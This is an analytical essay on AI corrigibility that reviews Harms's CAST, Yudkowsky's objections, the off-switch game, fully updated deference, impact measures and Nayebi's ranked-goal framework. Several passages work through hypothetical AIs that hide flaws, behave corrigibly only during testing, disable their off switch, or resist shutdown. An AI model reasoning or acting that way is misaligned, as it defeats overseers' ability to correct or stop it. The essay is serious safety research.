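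Harms also denies that trying to help people is enough to give an AI a basin. Turner had proposed renaming Christiano's basin after "intent alignment", meaning that the AI makes an honest effort to work out what we want and bring it about. Harms replies with the example of an AI that can get 90 percent of its maximum utility by giving people what they want. The other 10 percent comes from a flaw, such as a liking for smiles. If the AI removes the flaw and serves people perfectly, it gets 90 percent. If it keeps the flaw and nudges people into caring more about smiles, it might get 82 percent from helping them and 9 percent from the smiles, for a total of 91 percent, so it keeps the flaw.

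An AI moves towards different goals only if it wants to have different goals. Part 1 of the sequence illustrates this with two AIs. The first is 60 percent devoted to paperclips and 40 percent to staples, and it keeps both goals. The second has a 60 percent wish to want only paperclips and a 40 percent wish to want only staples, and it soon rewrites itself to want only paperclips. Harms argues that corrigibility includes a wish about the AI's own goals, because a corrigible AI wants its principal to be able to change what it wants.

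His arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI gets 90 percent of its utility from being corrigible and 10 percent from smiles. If it reports that it likes smiles and people remove that preference, it can expect at most 90 points. If it says nothing, it might get 85 points from corrigibility and 9 from smiles, for a total of 94. This AI is drawn into the basin only if hiding a flaw would lose it more utility than the flaw provides. Harms's argument is stronger for a different kind of near miss from part 1, an AI that defers to wise adults but not to less competent ones. That AI has no second goal to protect, and a wise adult could correct it.

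### Squiggles and anti-naturalness

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long LessWrong comment about Christiano's research plans. He expected training by example to produce a system that mostly does what the examples show, but with exceptions he called "weird squiggles", which no realistic amount of computing power would remove. He also thought an AI doing anything difficult would run into these exceptions on its own, because a plan that achieves something difficult is already unusual compared with the examples.

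Harms accepts that a first attempt will have such exceptions. He would train the AI to stop and raise an alarm whenever a situation looked unfamiliar, much as a bomb detector can flag every doubtful bag and gradually learn which ones are harmless. He also sees no reason for an AI's thoughts in a controlled laboratory to resemble the hostile inputs that break today's systems. This second reply is weak because an AI that compares a million plans and takes the one with the highest score will tend to choose plans whose scores are too high by mistake, even if nobody is trying to fool it. An AI that stops at the first adequate plan would be less prone to this error, and Harms wants that trait.

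Yudkowsky's second objection is that deference is "anti-natural". He imagines a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although it is 3 times 17, and keeps believing this however much it learns. Such a mind is possible, but training an AI on examples of what people would say if 51 were prime wouldn't produce one, because everything else the AI learned would lead it to correct the error. He thinks an AI would tend to lose deference in the same way, since almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it.

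Harms answers that an AI can say 51 is prime without believing it, and that training an AI to lie about 51 is fairly easy. He thinks corrigibility doesn't require a false belief either. He compares it to driving in circles, which almost no agent would choose to do because it wastes time and fuel, but which is easy to train a machine to do. So a behavior can conflict with the instrumental drives and still be easy to teach.

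The comparison answers half of Yudkowsky's objection by showing that a goal can be unusual without being hard to find. But Yudkowsky was also asking whether deference would last as the AI grew more capable and reflected on itself. A very intelligent machine devoted to driving in circles would have reason to secure its fuel supply and keep people off the track, so the instrumental drives would return. Corrigibility is supposed to prevent that, and the example gives no evidence that it can.

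Harms also replies to Yudkowsky's claim that kinds of behaviour that don't simply reduce to a utility function are hard to preserve in a more powerful AI. Harms supposes a measure C that takes the whole history of the world and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how corrigible an agent has been to its principal. An agent that maximised C would be corrigible. Nobody can write C down, but the same is true of a measure of beauty in poems, and Harms thinks it reasonable to train an AI to write beautiful ones. The argument works logically, since utility can depend on histories. But, as in the exchange with Thornley, the important question is which preferences people can train, and here also whether a more intelligent AI would keep them.

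### The dispute in 2025

MIRI restated its view in 2025, in online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that includes the heading "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'". Nobody had produced a really good idea at MIRI's workshops on the problem, even though the participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. An earlier draft said that the "technical intuitions" from this work were the real reason for MIRI's confidence. A LessWrong reader objected that it was crazy to rely on intuitions nobody else could inspect when human extinction was at stake.

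Harms wrote in the discussion that he still didn't know whether anti-naturalness or the basin would prove stronger. He thought people would basically have to test it and hope that the result held for superintelligence, and he didn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so sure. Another commenter offered a reason: an AI that had learned some other goal would also behave corrigibly during testing, because that would serve its goal, and present training methods give no way to tell it from an AI that is actually corrigible. This argument is stronger than the one about 51, and the point about driving in circles doesn't answer it.

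Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, has a narrower complaint. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, he agrees that corrigibility is a better first target than human values because it would leave room for mistakes, but he doubts that engineers can reach it by patching failures one at a time. Harms replies that an AI that is almost corrigible could still help, for example by telling people about a way to make it misbehave before anyone used it. But he concedes much of Gillen's point. Even if the AI shuts down on command when something looks wrong, the engineers may not know what the fault was, and adding training examples may remove the symptom while only hiding the flaw. Harms also tells Doom Debates that persuading today's AI companies to aim for corrigibility wouldn't change his estimate of the chance of disaster, because too many other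 problems would remain.

In November 2025 Harms published "Serious Flaws in CAST". He still considered corrigibility the least bad target for anyone building very powerful AI, but withdrew much of his argument that it could be reached.

The first flaw was in his mathematical measure of a person's power, which he had hoped an AI could maximise. In simplified form it is:

power = the average of v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

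Here *v* and *w* are two sets of values drawn at random from those a person might have. The function f gives the outcome the AI brings about when a person has the first set of values but acts on the second, and *v* scores that outcome. The formula measures how much better the outcome is by the standard of *v* when the person acts on *v* than on *w*. Harms subtracted the second term so that a powerless person would score zero.

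Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink scores 1, the wrong one 0, and a ruined world −10. An obedient AI serves whatever the person orders. When *v* and *w* differ, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. When they are the same, the terms cancel, so the average is 0.5. A second AI serves the order if the person really wants the other drink, and ruins the world if the person wants what they ordered. When *v* and *w* differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −10, a difference of 11. When they are the same, the terms still cancel, so the average is 5.5. Real people who order tea usually want tea, so the AI with the higher average ruins the world.

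Dropping the second term removes this incentive, but if a person's instructions are unclear, the AI may then do whatever would suit most sets of values, which could mean gathering power until the instructions become clear. Harms kept the formula only as a cautionary tale. As far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had checked it seriously. The failure doesn't prove that C is impossible, but the formula was Harms's own attempt to measure something like it, and its error went unnoticed for more than a year.

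The second flaw was in the basin picture, and Harms credits Gillen with persuading him of it. In that picture, two AIs are close together if they are similarly corrigible. But engineers change an AI by altering its parameters or design, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a very large alteration. Harms imagines that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The last step would then mean building an almost entirely new kind of mind, which might land outside the basin. One reader replied that people would have to be careful with large changes, and might not need them. Gillen asked how anyone could tell whether they were still in the basin.

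Harms's third concern was that the signs of a fault would disappear before the fault was fixed. An engineer who stops an engine's grinding noise without fixing the cause will find out when driving the car, but finding out by running a very powerful AI could be fatal. Harms now sees very little hope without a theory that predicts which faults to look for. This goes further than the warnings in the original sequence, which described a way to reach corrigibility with ordinary training methods and patient experiments. One sympathetic reader blamed current methods of training and checking AI rather than CAST. That may be right, but Harms had offered CAST as a plan that could work with those methods.

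Experiments could at least show how models that are nearly corrigible respond when people try to correct them. But in an October 2025 interview, Harms told Wiblin that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

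## Uncertainty about human wishes, limits on impact, and measures of human influence

Harms wants an AI to value being corrected. A group led by Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed a different reason for an AI to leave its off switch alone. Their AI wants whatever people want but is unsure what that is, so it can learn something about their wishes when a person reaches for the switch.

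### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot and a human with a single decision to make. The robot, whose only aim is to do what is best for the human, has an action in mind. It can take the action at once, bypassing its off switch; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

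Suppose the depot AI has drawn up a new delivery schedule. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the schedule is worth +4 to the owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −6. Using the schedule at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. If the AI waits, and the owner always approves a good schedule and vetoes a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot benefits because the human's choice depends on how good the action is, so it would gain nothing by waiting for a human who pressed the switch at random.

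Real owners make mistakes. If this one errs 20 percent of the time, the AI gets to use only 80 percent of good schedules and 20 percent of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.44.

| The AI's belief | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure the schedule is good | 0 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Certain it is good | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

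An AI that is certain its action is worth +4 loses 0.8 on average by waiting for a fallible owner, so it stops deferring. With these numbers, it stops once it is more than about 86 percent sure the action is worth +4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The human's responsiveness, r, is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain or the human is perceptive, but it has more to lose from being overruled if its opinion is strong.

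"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot should sometimes act without waiting for a human. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, the goal of driving safely is clear and the toddler knows very little about driving, so the paper considers it irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. It also warns designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that would make the robot less useful.

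Later work has made the result look more fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), drops the assumption that the human can see everything relevant. It shows that an AI may then do best by avoiding shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the AI defer less.

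### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the depot AI could find out whether the schedule was good by reading the owner's old emails. If it disables the switch and reads them, it will use the schedule only if it is good, which is worth 2.4. Leaving the decision to the fallible owner is worth 1.44. The AI therefore disables the switch while it is still unsure about the schedule, even though its only goal is to serve the owner.

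Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer to people only while they can still teach it something about that goal. Losing that reason would do little harm if the AI had learned the right goal. But an AI that is wrongly certain of +4, and knows that the owner errs one time in five, will treat a press of the switch as one of the owner's errors.

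*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem by describing an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour that is. People trying to shut it down point out that it doesn't yet know the colour, so it asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

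In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Russell defended assistance games, the wider family of models in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences it must infer from behaviour. He said an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given every other goal a probability of zero. If they had ruled out the true goal but allowed one that was 0.1 percent different, he argued, people would still get 99.9 percent of what they wanted, probably far more than they could manage alone. He also argued that gathering more information is itself an action, so the AI would ask permission before gathering it unless that was guaranteed to be harmless.

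Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't need to be certain to stop deferring. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and it can foresee that point and start protecting itself earlier. He also expected any learning rule people now know how to write to settle on something far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to switch off, which is different from an AI that would let people switch it off.

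Russell's point about starting probabilities answers the paperclip story well, but his point about asking permission is weaker because it depends on the human making no mistakes. If the owner can make mistakes, the AI asks only while its uncertainty outweighs the owner's error rate. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain it would learn people's actual preferences. Ryan Carey's work, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, supports Yudkowsky's worry, since an AI that starts with a mistaken view of people's values or rationality can resist correction even within an assistance game.

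Some defenders see nothing wrong with the fact that the AI will stop deferring to people. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI able to deduce what people value would eventually do at least as well without their corrections. That may be true of an AI that learns correctly, but people want an off switch in case it learns the wrong values.

### What Harms would probably say

Harms's review doesn't analyse the off-switch game, so readers have to infer his view of it. In the review, he agrees with the 2015 "Corrigibility" paper that uncertainty about values is not enough to make an AI corrigible. He also endorses Christiano's warning about slight differences in values, which Christiano extended to assistance games.

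In his essay on corrigibility as an "outside view", Turner suggested that an AI should study how often its own reasoning goes wrong and defer to people accordingly, which he called "calibrated deference". Harms strongly objects that this isn't deference. If Alice gives Bob an order and Bob obeys only after deciding that obeying would be good, he is treating her order as advice. Harms writes that no amount of uncertainty about the goal changes this. He would approve of such an AI if its values were right, but thinks it would be unacceptably deadly if they were wrong.

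In a reply to Herd in the comments on part 3b, Harms mentions fully updated deference by name. He imagines a machine that reads his innermost desires and arranges the world to satisfy them. If the machine is confident that it knows better than he does, it won't shut down when he tells it to. Harms therefore doesn't consider it corrigible, even if it is right about what he wants.

It seems to follow that Harms would not call the robot in the off-switch game corrigible even while it waits, because it waits only to get information. His own AI, if it were certain that the schedule was worth +4, would still let the owner decide and accept the expected 3.2. Keeping a fallible person in charge therefore lowers the expected value by 0.8. Russell's robot avoids that loss, which is an advantage if its estimate is right.

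One of the lists LessWrong users posted in 2022 proposed an AI that is unsure of its task and asks people about it. Harms thought this was fine as one trait among others, as long as nobody expected it to produce corrigibility.

### Low impact

Another way to protect people from an AI with the wrong goal is to limit how much it changes the world. An impact measure is a formula that scores this change, so that designers can subtract the score from the AI's reward. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The AI has a main task and a list of other goals it isn't pursuing. Its penalty depends on how much an action changes its ability to achieve those other goals, compared with doing nothing.

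Suppose the depot AI is thinking of buying all the fuel in town, and the designers have listed three other goals, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Goal | If the AI does nothing | If it buys the fuel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances can run | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The AI could deliver to the next town | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The off switch works | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average change is 0.3. The designers multiply this by a weight they choose, and the AI buys the fuel only if the benefit to its task exceeds the result. Increases count as well as decreases, so the AI is also penalized for gaining power it doesn't need.

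The review doesn't discuss attainable utility preservation. The closest proposal it covers, from one of the 2022 lists, would penalise an AI for acquiring resources, using a measure of how closely the AI's behaviour is linked to distant parts of the environment. Harms expected that such a penalty would either be too weak to matter or make the AI useless or unpredictable.

Harms discusses impact mainly when he reviews an item on Yudkowsky's list in *Project Lawful*. Yudkowsky wants the AI to avoid side effects beyond those that any reasonable solution would have, but warns that telling it to minimize its impact would go badly. The AI might freeze the universe in whatever state counted as the least change. If it cured a patient's cancer, it might make sure the patient died anyway, to limit the wider effects of the cure.

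Harms thinks low impact is simpler than this because it should follow from corrigibility. An AI that wants people to be able to fix its mistakes will prefer small changes because they are easier to fix, and it has no separate quantity to minimise. It would have no reason to kill the cured patient, since a death is about the hardest outcome to correct. Harms also finds it interesting that Yudkowsky's list doesn't mention reversibility.

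Harms applies the same reasoning to Wentworth's proposal that an AI should avoid affecting, or even thinking about, anything outside a small region. Wentworth had noticed that the two rules conflict, because an AI can't avoid affecting distant things without thinking about them. Harms answers that the AI needs a reason for staying local, or it will keep stopping with errors or behave erratically. This explains well why a bare penalty can backfire, but it doesn't show that an AI trained to be corrigible would judge impact well. A formula at least gives engineers a number to check.

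### Turner's two measures

Turner had also tried to say what people want from corrigibility, and arrived at a property he called non-obstruction. Given a set of goals that people might have, an AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in the set, people can expect to do at least as well by turning it on as by leaving it off. Designers don't need to know which goal is the right one, only that the set contains it.

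Suppose people would score 50 on each of three possible goals without the AI. An AI that raises the scores to 90, 70 and 55 is non-obstructive. If it instead raised two of them to 100 and lowered the third to 40, it would be obstructive, because people might have the third goal.

Turner argued that people want corrigibility mainly because it tends to produce non-obstruction. Harms replies that a stand-in is useful only if it is easier to work with than what it stands for. People can observe whether an AI hides its plans or resists a command, but to check non-obstruction they would have to know how the future would have gone without the AI, judged by every goal in the set. Turner admits this would be hard in practice and recommends aiming for corrigibility. Harms asks why, in that case, one shouldn't talk directly about an AI that makes things go robustly better.

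Turner could reply that a set of goals is easier to specify than the single right one. Harms's own failed formula for power similarly averaged over values that a person might have had.

Turner and Harms also disagree about an AI that has no wish to resist correction but acts too fast for anyone to correct it. Turner calls it corrigible but obstructive, while Harms calls it incorrigible. Harms's label fits his definition, because people have no real power over an AI they can never correct in time.

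Turner's other proposal is a measure of corrigibility itself, and Harms calls the essay containing it his favourite in Turner's series. He knew of no one else who had attempted such a measure. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Turner measures how much the human's policy now could determine the AI's policy at some later time:

corrigibility = the maximum of I(human's policy now; AI's policy later)

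Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing provides about another. The maximum is over ways of assigning probabilities to the human's possible policies. If the human had eight possible policies, and each would lead to a different policy in the AI, the score would be 3 bits.

Turner pointed out that an AI that always did the opposite of what people asked would score as well as an obedient one. Harms adds a case from a commenter, in which typing a secret password would disable the AI and reprogram it. If there were 1,024 such passwords, each installing a different policy, the AI could score 10 bits, far more than the obedient AI with eight settings. It could get this score even though its owner doesn't know any of the passwords and it is turning everything into paperclips.

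Turner described the measure as counting "cognitively accessible" ways to modify the AI, and a strict reading of that phrase might exclude a password that nobody knows. That reading wouldn't answer Harms's other example, an AI that promises to do exactly what people say if all the stars turn into jellybeans. Their wishes would shape the AI's policy, but only for a situation that never arises. Harms wants a measure of whether people actually make the important decisions, and this one counts influence regardless of what it affects. He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the formalism, because he hadn't closely read the earlier paper Turner based it on.

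### Nayebi's ranked goals

Harms had argued that corrigibility can't be built piece by piece. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), tries to build it that way, using a version of the off-switch game in which the AI can also send messages. The AI receives five scores, in order of importance:

1. **Deference:** +1 for announcing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
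2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing whether the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a version of the attainable utility penalty for an AI that can't see the whole state of the world.
5. **Task reward:** the value of what happens, up to a fixed limit.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. If the task score always lies between −6 and 6, and any impact that matters scores at least 0.5, weights of 45, 27, 26, 25 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

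The depot AI that is certain of +4 now gets 45 points for waiting and expects 3.2 from the task, for a total of 48.2. If it acts at once, it gets −45 plus 4, or −41, before any penalty for bypassing the switch. It therefore waits, no matter how sure it is or how often the owner makes mistakes. The limit on the task score prevents the kind of trade that Harms objected to in Byrnes's weighted average.

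Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal AI of this kind waits for approval, leaves the off switch unchanged, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, then does its task as well as those rules allow. This satisfies all of the 2015 conditions except the one about successors. Because the AI values deference directly, the result doesn't depend on what the AI or the human knows. The result alone doesn't guarantee good outcomes, so Nayebi also assumes that the human will switch the AI off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is safe on average.

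A second theorem covers many rounds and allows for small errors in learning the scores and in planning. Nayebi requires every new agent the AI creates to inherit the same five scores. If the errors are small enough, the theorem limits the chance that the AI will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible.

This theorem rests on a severe assumption, that the AI cares far less about the next round than the current one. Let γ be the value it puts on the next round relative to the current one. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by its limit. The smallest margin can't be larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is less than 1/9. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that cares about next month's deliveries nearly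 as much as today's.

Nayebi says the framework is not ready to use on current language models, and someone would still have to train an AI to have these scores. If an attacker rewrites the AI, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, but testers can check whether it misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

The single-round proof counts against a strong form of Harms's claim because it shows that, at least in a small model, separate parts can coexist without undermining each other. It also supports Harms on another point, since the most important part is a direct preference for deferring to people. But the five parts leave out some of what Harms means by corrigibility. If the off switch breaks by itself, the second score penalises the AI for repairing it, because a repair changes whether the switch works. That conflicts with one of the 2015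 paper's four signs of a corrigible agent. The third score also allows true but misleading statements. Nayebi relies on the impact penalty to block them when they lead towards something irreversible, whereas Harms's definition always rules them out.

The strict order also makes the AI slow to act when asking first does harm. In the example of Cora's unattended candle, Nayebi's AI would ask for permission and let the candle burn until somebody answered.
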